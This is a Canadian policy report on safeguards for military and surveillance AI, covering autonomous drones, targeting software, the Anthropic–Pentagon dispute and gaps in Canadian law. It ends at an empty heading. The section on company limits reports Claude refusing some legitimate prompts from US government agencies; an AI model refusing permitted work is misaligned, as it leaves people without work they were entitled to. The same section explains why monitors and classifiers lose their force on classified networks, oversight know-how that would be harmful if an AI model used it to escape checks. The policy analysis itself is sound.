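# Canadian policy options for safeguards on military and surveillance uses of advanced AI

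## Military and surveillance AI, and the Canadian bodies that use it

Armed forces, police and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to pick out targets, steer drones, defend networks and search large stores of personal data. Canada does some of this itself, but it also shares intelligence with allies and depends on foreign companies for much of the computing and many of the models. Canada therefore has to set rules for its own soldiers, police and spies, and gain whatever influence it can over systems that others build and operate.

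Because so much of the technology comes from elsewhere, writers on the subject often call Canada a *middle power*, meaning a state with real diplomatic and economic weight but without the scale of the United States or China. Scholars dispute the term. Some rank states by wealth, population and military strength, while others look at conduct, such as a habit of building coalitions and working through international bodies. Writers on AI tend not to address this dispute. Marijan, in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, calls Canada a middle power because it cannot match the United States or China, without defining the term further. War on the Rocks (2026) applies the label to the United Kingdom, a nuclear-armed permanent member of the UN Security Council, because it lacks enough computing power of its own and guaranteed access to the best models. By that test, nearly every country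 except the United States and China is a middle power, and the term describes dependence more than rank.

### Four kinds of system

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. These models are hard to regulate by sector because the same model can draft a company's emails and summarise intelligence reports. The US military reportedly used Claude to support its action in Venezuela, according to War on the Rocks, and Anthropic and the Pentagon have since been in dispute over the company's limits on military work.

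An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, describes a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones in this way. A Ukrainian drone developer said the drones had no communications link and relied on onboard software to identify and attack Russian soldiers. Canada is among the states discussing limits on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

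A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, while a person formally decides. The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Amnesty International and an independent UN commission accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, in part through Lavender. Israel denies this. War on the Rocks cites officers who reported spending about 20 seconds reviewing a target that an algorithm had identified. If that is accurate, such a system differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon. Many states and campaigners therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, meaning human judgement over the use of force that is informed, timely and able to change the outcome. States disagree on the exact standard, but a 20-second review seems unlikely to meet it unless somebody had already checked the target properly.

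*Bulk analysis* means using AI to draw conclusions about many people from large combined datasets, without prior suspicion of each person. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and let police upload a face to search for matches, so each search included people whom no officer had reason to suspect. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) used the service until 2020.

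### Two cases from 2026

On the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in early 2026, the United States hit over 1,000 targets, according to US Central Command. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but many teams worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single strike. Areej attributes the pace partly to AI-assisted systems, without giving evidence for how much they contributed. War on the Rocks also reports that the American and Israeli militaries use AI to identify and select targets in the war, but it doesn't quantify AI's share of the work either.

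The most serious allegation concerns a US strike on a school. An algorithm reportedly identified the target using data that was allegedly out of date, and the people reviewing it did not catch the error. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike is a potential war crime, a standard well short of that needed for a conviction. This finding concerns the strike's legality and does not establish what the software did. If outdated data caused the error, a human analyst using the same data could have made the same mistake. The main concern about AI here is that when software produces targets faster, reviewers have less time to check whether the data is current.

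The Zaporizhzhia case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, which Meduza (2026) summarised the same day. Operators sent the drone toward a particular gas station, but onboard software chose the aim point in the last stretch of the flight, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians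 in Ukraine* reports.

Most of the evidence that nobody was steering the drone is physical. Ukrainian air defence officials said it flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Investigators recovered unencrypted computing modules, from which they read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the classes of object to attack. The drone apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and that the company says it does not sell in Russia.

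The deaths and the make of the hardware are well established. Ukrainian officials, and specialists who examined the wreckage, inferred that the drone was fully autonomous in its final approach. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the inference is strong because other experts could check the same code and components. Some retellings go beyond the evidence. War on the Rocks relays a description of a weapon with "no human involvement", although people chose the gas station and launched the drone. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made the narrower claim that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a *Russian* drone with fully autonomous targeting.

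The aircraft missed, and no one has reported that its software mistook a person for a propane tank. Because it was autonomous, there was no pilot who might have seen the building in time or called off the attack. Both sides are moving toward this kind of autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently ousted defence minister, told the Times that Kyiv had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Zaporizhzhia has put plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

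### What the Canadian agencies do, and what they have disclosed

Two of the five federal organisations that matter most are the Department of National Defence (DND), which makes defence policy and manages the money and equipment, and the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF), which carry out operations. In 2024 they published a joint AI strategy that aims to make them "AI-enabled" by 2030. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) listed "building capacity in artificial intelligence, cyber, quantum, and space" in a June 2025 plan for rebuilding the military. Both are statements of intent and do not list the targeting or surveillance tools Canadian units operate today.

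The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's signals intelligence and cyber agency. It intercepts foreign communications, defends federal networks and can conduct cyber operations abroad. Its statute bars it from directing those activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, though it may assist the police, the military or the domestic intelligence service under their legal authority. CSE has publicly described machine-learning tools that detect phishing campaigns and suspicious activity on government systems. It has said much less about AI in foreign intelligence, where bulk analysis would be most likely.

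The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates espionage, terrorism, foreign interference and similar threats, and advises the government on them. Its officers have no power of arrest. CSIS has publicly disclosed little about the AI tools it uses.

The RCMP enforces federal law, including national security offences, and is also the local police across much of the country under contract. Its best-known use of AI is Clearview, which it at first denied using, then admitted to using in early 2020. In 2021 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the RCMP had broken the *Privacy Act* by collecting personal information from a company that had gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed but agreed to change how it vets new technology.

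The public record is fuller on cyber defence, which few people object to, than on targeting, foreign intelligence or the analysis of personal data. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review secret activities after the fact, but outsiders see only what the agency can publish.

### Misuse by whom?

Debates about AI safeguards often run together three problems that call for different remedies.

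Canada's own agencies may misuse AI, as the RCMP did with Clearview. Parliament has the most direct power over these agencies because it passes the laws that govern them and approves their funding. The main obstacles to safeguards are secrecy and a lack of political will.

Allies or customers may misuse Canadian technology or data. A foreign ministry might buy a Canadian language model to process visa files and later use it to sort dissidents. An ally might feed Canadian intelligence into a targeting system that Canadian law would not permit. These examples are hypothetical, but the exposure is growing because the government plans to export Canadian foundation models and counts the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia among its AI partners. Once a model or dataset has left the country, Canada can influence its use only through the conditions it attached beforehand and its leverage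 over future sales or exchanges.

Foreign states may also use AI against people in Canada. In a 2026 forum on AI and Canadian security, the former diplomat Jennifer Irish, the former intelligence and military official Dave McMahon, and da Mota warned that generative AI can assist disinformation, cyberattacks and *transnational repression*, in which governments harass or coerce exiles and diaspora communities in other countries. Prime Minister Mark Carney has also warned that reliance on outside suppliers creates "real risks that foreign entities could access Canadian data", as AP reports in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used against Canadians* (2026). No Canadian statute will restrain a hostile intelligence service acting from its own territory, so protection depends on detection, secure systems and diplomacy.

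Addressing one of these problems can also worsen another. Irish and McMahon urge Canada to counter foreign threats by making more use of AI to detect cyberattacks and foreign manipulation. They may well be right, but doing so would give more powerful analytical tools to Canadian agencies that have so far been slow to explain the ones they have.

### "AI for All" and the National Security Strategy

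The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched a national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The strategy, published as *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, mainly aims to get more Canadians to use AI. The government wants business adoption to rise from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 and says this requires trust.

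The government promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies AI risks and evaluates models. It also promises a certification programme for trustworthy products, online safety laws, and work with frontier AI companies to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats. Its privacy commitments leave a gap that matters for surveillance. For companies, the government commits to modernising the law and enshrining a fundamental right to privacy, but for its own use of personal information, it commits only to continue reviewing the *Privacy Act*.

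On sovereignty, the government plans to build key capabilities at home where possible and otherwise to work with allies or buy what the market offers. It promises a public supercomputer and large data centres, and says the infrastructure must operate under Canadian control and law. It also promises support for domestic foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and presents the Toronto company Cohere as Canada's commercial champion in the field. It intends to expand the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026 to share models, infrastructure and research.

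ISED's strategy says very little about military and security matters, and several critics have called it silent on them. ISED mentions that investments will favour *dual-use* applications, which have both civilian and military uses, and that Britain and Canada are working together on "defence AI". It promises to speed up the deployment of Canadian AI for threat detection and cyber defence in partnership with police and intelligence agencies, and it warns that dependence on foreign models could give others leverage over defence applications. These passages all concern getting or using the technology, and none limits what soldiers, police or spies may do with it.

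Conservative deputy leader Melissa Lantsman told Global News that the promised safety and security were "nowhere to be found in the documents". She overstated the problem, given the funding for the safety institute, but had a point about the lack of detail. *AI for All, Security for Whom* (Eom, 2026) is more accurate in arguing that the strategy uses the language of security but is structured as an industrial policy. Marijan argues that Ottawa treats AI largely as a domestic economic matter, while Washington and Beijing treat it as a source of strategic power. She wants an AI foreign policy that covers export controls, military AI and dealings with rivals as well as friends.

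The critics agree on the omission but disagree about what the government should add. Matthew da Mota, of the Canadian Shield Institute, argues that the government "mistakes ownership for control", and he worries that AI in military decisions will erode the judgement it is supposed to support. Balkan Devlen, writing in the same forum, wants Canada to plan for catastrophic risks such as loss of human control over advanced systems and war between great powers. Irish and McMahon stress capability. A strategy could satisfy some of these critics by covering defence at length without including any safeguards.

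On 29 October, the Privy Council Office published the National Security Strategy that the forum's contributors had still been waiting for, *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026). It is the first since 2004 and only 13 pages long. *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die By How It Treats Digital Sovereignty* (da Mota, 2026) explains that more detailed policies on defence, intelligence, public safety, foreign affairs and economic security are to follow.

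According to BetaKit's *Canada's new national security strategy puts tech front and centre*, the strategy ranks frontier AI with great-power rivalry and pandemics as a challenge for Canada to withstand, and the government plans to strengthen CSE and CSIS and to invest in AI and secure cloud systems for processing intelligence. On the same day, Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, and AI minister Evan Solomon told BetaKit that "sovereignty is a form of safety". Sovereignty protects against a foreign supplier that might cut off access or hand over data, but not against misuse by a Canadian agency, which can search a database just as improperly with a Canadian model.

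The government promises to modernise the agencies' legal authorities "while protecting rights", as NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026) puts it, but gives few specifics about limits. Proposals for new national security legislation are due within the strategy's first year, so by late October 2027. A review of the whole system, including the oversight bodies, need only come before the government updates the strategy, which it has given itself up to four years to do. The agencies could therefore have new powers well before anyone has decided whether their oversight bodies are strong enough.

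## Limits set by AI companies on government customers

While the Canadian government is working on new national security legislation, the companies that sell military and surveillance AI set some of the most specific limits on its use. In 2026, a dispute between the American company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested how well such limits hold when a powerful customer rejects them. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, a name that also appears in many of the case documents.

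### How a company restricts use

AI companies most often set limits through a *usage policy*, a list of forbidden purposes that customers must accept to use the service. Large customers often negotiate their own version. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave the Pentagon a looser policy than it gave commercial customers, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

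A company can also train its model to refuse certain requests. If the company can see activity on the servers running the model, it can monitor use with *classifiers* (programs that flag or block suspicious requests) and cut off customers who break the rules.

A company largely loses the ability to monitor or withdraw a model on a classified network that it cannot see. After Anthropic handed its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The usage policy still bound the Pentagon by contract, but Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, but the old one would keep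 running.

Trained refusals remain after the move because they are part of the model, but they are a crude safeguard. A model may refuse to help build a weapon, but it often lacks the information needed to determine whether a file of phone locations covers Americans or foreigners, or whether an officer will properly check the target list it helped to write. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, so it can reject one that refuses too much.

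### From contract to blacklisting

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a *lawful-use clause*, a contract term that lets a government customer use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two exceptions, which had been in its Pentagon terms from the start. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services.

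Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would declare Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that its product was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

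Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February, giving a different reason for each exception. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them.

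At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which reached the company on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

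### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Even a complete victory would not have obliged the Pentagon to accept either exception, though it would have protected Anthropic's other business and its right to criticise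 the government.

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which in April declined to suspend the designation and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that she read the Act as requiring malicious intent.

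The majority accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and they thought it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. If the ruling stands, limits trained into a model can be grounds for excluding the company that built it, even though they are the safeguard most likely to keep working on a classified network.

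The ruling may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample. For now, both judgments apply, so the government cannot enforce the broader measures that Judge Lin struck down, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts.

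### Eight months to remove a model

The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but needed longer. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that staff were stalling in March and that some had gone back to Microsoft Excel for work Claude used to do. One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Claude was also built into Maven Smart System, the platform that the data company Palantir runs for intelligence analysis and targeting.

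In late August, Michael said that the Pentagon had removed more than 90 percent of Anthropic's software from its systems and would finish by the end of September (*Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена*, 2026, in Russian). His figure covered software across the whole department, so it does not show how much classified work had moved. Vincent (2026) reported on the classified work on 11 September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

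MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson confirmed, eight months after the designation, that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* reports that people familiar with the work told the BBC the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. If they are right, the last few percent of the software included some of the most important uses. Anthropic therefore had some leverage, because replacing its software was slow and costly, but the Pentagon was willing to accept the delay and expense, and it had other suppliers.

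### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle with Hegseth. OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless says it has three red lines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

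OpenAI says it can verify compliance with these limits because its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and updates. It also promises to keep its own personnel involved. In principle, this fixes the main weakness in Anthropic's arrangement, which relied on a contract without giving Anthropic a way to check compliance. The public has no evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements of how well this works in practice.

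The cloud-only rule would keep OpenAI's models out of drones that run their software on board, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia. It would not stop analysts from using a model in a data centre for decision support, such as drawing up target lists.

The surveillance promise drew more criticism. OpenAI said it was confident that mass surveillance of "U.S. persons" could not happen under the deal, partly because existing law heavily restricts the Pentagon's domestic surveillance. But Amodei had complained that existing law allows too much, so citing it doesn't answer him. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, since Hegseth had refused to concede the same points a few hours earlier. In early March Altman announced stricter wording on domestic surveillance and said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies,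 such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) judged that the company's changing explanations had only raised more questions.

### Companies or elected governments?

Hegseth's central complaint was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that the company had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

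The underlying worry would remain without that episode. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Commanders need to know that a tool will work when they turn to it. Also, voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic, and Amodei's successors would be free to drop the two exceptions he defended.

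Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. His case is strongest on weapons, where he made a claim about his own product. A manufacturer has good reason not to sell a product for a use in which it believes the product will fail and kill people, and it knows things about the product that the buyer may not. His case on mass surveillance is weaker. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main objection was a political judgement about what a democracy should permit, and an AI company has no special standing to make that judgement.

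Still, the Pentagon's position did not simply reflect the will of the voters. The lawful-use requirement came from a memorandum by Hegseth, and Congress had not voted to let the military analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk. Amodei noted that members of both parties opposed the practice. Where the law does not address a practice, a lawful-use clause leaves the decision to whoever runs the department. A company's refusal can temporarily fill that gap and alert legislators to it. But it is a poor permanent safeguard, because the department needs only one willing competitor to get around it.

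### What the limits mean for people in Canada

Neither company's surveillance limit covers most people in Canada. Anthropic's exception covered mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei said in the same statement that the company supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which for a US agency includes intelligence on people in Canada. OpenAI's assurance covers "U.S. persons", a term that in US law generally means citizens and permanent residents, so it would include an American living in Toronto but not most other residents of the city. A lawful-use clause would not help those residents either, because US law gives foreigners abroad much weaker protection. Diplomatic understandings between allies may still restrain US agencies.

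OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA might protect Canadians more than its red line on domestic surveillance does, because the NSA is the main American agency for intercepting foreign communications. The exclusion keeps OpenAI's models from the agency, so it protects people of any nationality. However, the NSA could still use another company's model, and OpenAI and the U.S. government could agree to change the exclusion.

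The weapons exception was broader, since it applied regardless of who the target was. It would have benefited Canadian troops serving beside American forces, and civilians anywhere. But it covered only fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could still use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, where a hurried human review can be the only check.

Canadian agencies that bought these models would need their own terms. If DND or CSE accepted a lawful-use clause, the limits would be those in Canadian law, including the *Privacy Act*, which the federal government is still reviewing. Canada could write stricter clauses, but its dependence on the suppliers would weaken its bargaining position, as the June 2026 loss of access to Anthropic models showed.

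Cohere, the main Canadian developer, would at least be subject to Canadian law. However, its public usage policy may not reflect what it would allow a defence customer to do, because companies negotiate separate terms for such work, as Anthropic did. A proper comparison would require reading the contract itself, including to see whether any limit on surveillance protects everyone or only Canadians. Cohere also markets *private deployment*, in which customers run a model on their own servers, even on networks with no internet connection. This keeps sensitive data out of the supplier's hands and is a large part of Cohere's appeal to governments. It also means that Cohere, like Anthropic before it, relies on a contract without being able to check whether the customer is following it.

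Cohere may also find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse a government's demands. Anthropic could afford to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, although it feared that the wider blacklisting would cost it billions. Ottawa is investing in Cohere, so a dispute over military or surveillance use would set the company against one of its most important backers.

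## Laws that would limit military use

A company's limits on how its AI is used bind only its own customers, and the Pentagon avoided Anthropic's limits by changing suppliers. An Act of Parliament would bind the Canadian Armed Forces no matter who built the software. Canada has no statute specific to military AI, so soldiers who use it work under the general law of war, internal orders and a strategy that no court can enforce.

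### What binds the forces now

*International humanitarian law* (IHL), the body of treaties and customary rules on the conduct of war, also applies to software. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off attacks if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. A weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific legitimate target is unlawful in itself. War crimes are offences under Canadian criminal law, but prosecutors generally have to prove what the accused intended or knew, which is hard when an officer trusted faulty software in good faith. The Canadian Armed Forces' main legal manual dates from 2001 and was still in use in 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law* (2024).

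The *National Defence Act* establishes who is in charge of the military. *Deputy Minister of National Defence*, a 2026 Department of National Defence briefing for its top civil servant, explains that Part I of the Act creates the department and sets out the minister's authority. The Chief of the Defence Staff commands the forces under the minister's direction. Disobeying a lawful command is an offence under the Act, so an internal order on AI can strictly bind the troops. The people who issued the order are less constrained, because they can amend it or grant exceptions without Parliament's approval.

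The Department of National Defence (2024) made the clearest Canadian statement on human control in its AI strategy, writing that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". Bill Blair, then the defence minister, said much the same that year at a summit in Seoul, where Canada and 60 other countries endorsed a document on responsible military AI, according to Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military*. But the department did not define "in the loop", and the phrase arguably covers an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds.

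The department acknowledged that some defence uses may fall outside the Treasury Board's AI rules for federal departments, and it told senior officials to develop their own guidance where no law or policy applies. It promised ethics principles, a risk framework and a central AI office, none of which existed when it published the strategy. It also wanted officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to make decisions about AI, to encourage innovation. That may suit the strategy's two worked examples, a program that predicts engine failures on navy ships and a chatbot that answers questions about uniforms, but it is much less suitable for a targeting tool.

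### A weapon review, step by step

The main legal check on a new weapon is a *weapon review* before anyone uses it. Canada ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1990. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

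Suppose the army wants to buy a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack and then dives on it. The office planning the purchase sends a written request for a legal review as early as possible, and no later than the end of Options Analysis, the second of five phases in a typical defence project. Military lawyers in the Office of the Judge Advocate General then gather information such as how the drone works and what the army wants it for. They check the drone against specific bans, such as those on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and against the general rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering. They give an opinion on whether using it would be lawful. Even if they approve it, the department or the government can restrict it as a matter of policy.

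The lawyers have some independence, since only another legal officer can command them in their legal work, according to the Government of Canada's *The Office of the Judge Advocate General*. On the Canadian Army Podcast's *Weapons & the Law*, Major Michael Smith, a military lawyer, discussed the check as a step that comes before the army buys or fires anything. Officials have also been updating the process. A Department of National Defence briefing note, *Chief of the Defence Staff/Deputy Minister Directive for Article 36 Legal Review* (2024), reached the deputy minister for signature in September 2024, but the public index that lists it gives only its title.

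The first problem AI poses for this process is that some systems may never be reviewed. A program that ranks targets does not fire anything, so it may not count as a weapon. Canada also reviews "means and methods" of warfare, a category arguably broad enough to cover such a program. But the office making the purchase has to request the review, and it has no reason to do so if it thinks it is buying an intelligence database. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines, among other questions, what states must review.

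The timing of the legal review is also a problem. During Options Analysis, officials are still comparing possible purchases, and the model that will run on the drone may not exist yet. After the drone enters service, the supplier may retrain the model several times. An update that teaches it to recognise a new rocket launcher could also make it mistake flatbed trucks for launchers. The government's procedure covers modified capabilities as well as new ones, but its public description does not specify how much a model must change to require another review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published the standard guide to these reviews in January 2006, well before modern machine learning.

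Lawyers also need evidence of how an AI weapon performs in different conditions. They can judge a blinding laser largely from its design, but their judgment of image recognition depends on how often the software is wrong, which varies with weather, terrain and what the enemy does to fool it. A drone that performs well over the Prairies in July may do badly over a snow-covered town. The lawyers could approve it conditionally, for example by allowing its use against armoured vehicles in open country but not in towns. Buchan argues for a similar approach, in which a review decides whether a complex technology is lawful and also helps commanders understand how they can lawfully use it.

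A permanent review body might find it easier to reopen old approvals. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017), Belgium has had one since 2002, a commission that advises its Chief of Defence on weapons the forces are studying or developing. It too sits within the military and can only advise.

### Why general AI laws leave the military out

Canada came fairly close to passing a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was part of Bill C-27. It would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks, publish plain-language descriptions of the systems and report material harm. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

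None of this would have applied to the military, because the Act contained a *national security exclusion*, a clause that takes defence or intelligence activity out of a law's scope. As the Library of Parliament explains, section 3 excluded federal institutions in general and separately excluded any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the Minister of National Defence, the Director of CSIS or the Chief of CSE. The government could have added other departments by regulation.

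The second exclusion mattered because it also covered private companies. A contractor building a targeting tool under the minister's direction would have had no duties under the Act. A witness quoted by openparliament.ca told a parliamentary committee that security agencies were openly interested in AI for surveillance and facial recognition, that no clear framework governed it, and that the bill should have closed this gap but did the opposite. The exclusion was also broader than secrecy required. It applied based on who controlled a system, regardless of what the system did, so it would have exempted software for booking dental appointments on a military base as well as software for choosing targets.

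The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, so it never reached a final vote, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). Nothing comparable has replaced it. In *Canada's AI Gamble* (2026), the law firm MLT Aikins describes the national AI strategy as conspicuously short on enforceable rules. The government's digital safety bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful conversations, which has little to do with weapons. It was not yet law in late September, when Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety during the session, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

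The European Union's AI Act has a similar exclusion, but it depends on the system's purpose. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so a company that sells one model to both hospitals and armies must still follow the Act when it sells to the hospitals. In practice, it can be hard to tell which systems are exempt, because national security overlaps with ordinary public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out.

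The EU's reasons for excluding military uses from its AI Act carry less weight in Canada. *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, relies partly on Article 4(2) of the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states and so limited the EU's power to regulate it. Canada's federal Parliament has full constitutional authority over defence. The EU's other main reason is that international law already governs military activity. That is true, but this approach relies heavily on weapon reviews, which were not designed for software that keeps changing.

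South Korea's AI Basic Act also has an exemption for defence. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes an exclusion for AI used solely for national defence and security. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes an exception for national security systems "or those designated by presidential decree", which sounds broader. Under either description, the law does not cover a military targeting system.

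These exclusions are partly justified, because general AI laws mostly regulate products and some of their requirements make no sense for weapons. A navy that published a plain-language description of how its missiles recognise ships, for example, would help enemies hide theirs. Deleting the exclusion from a future Canadian AI law would therefore be a poor solution. Parliament would do better to write separate rules for the military, most likely as amendments to the *National Defence Act*.

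### What Parliament could require

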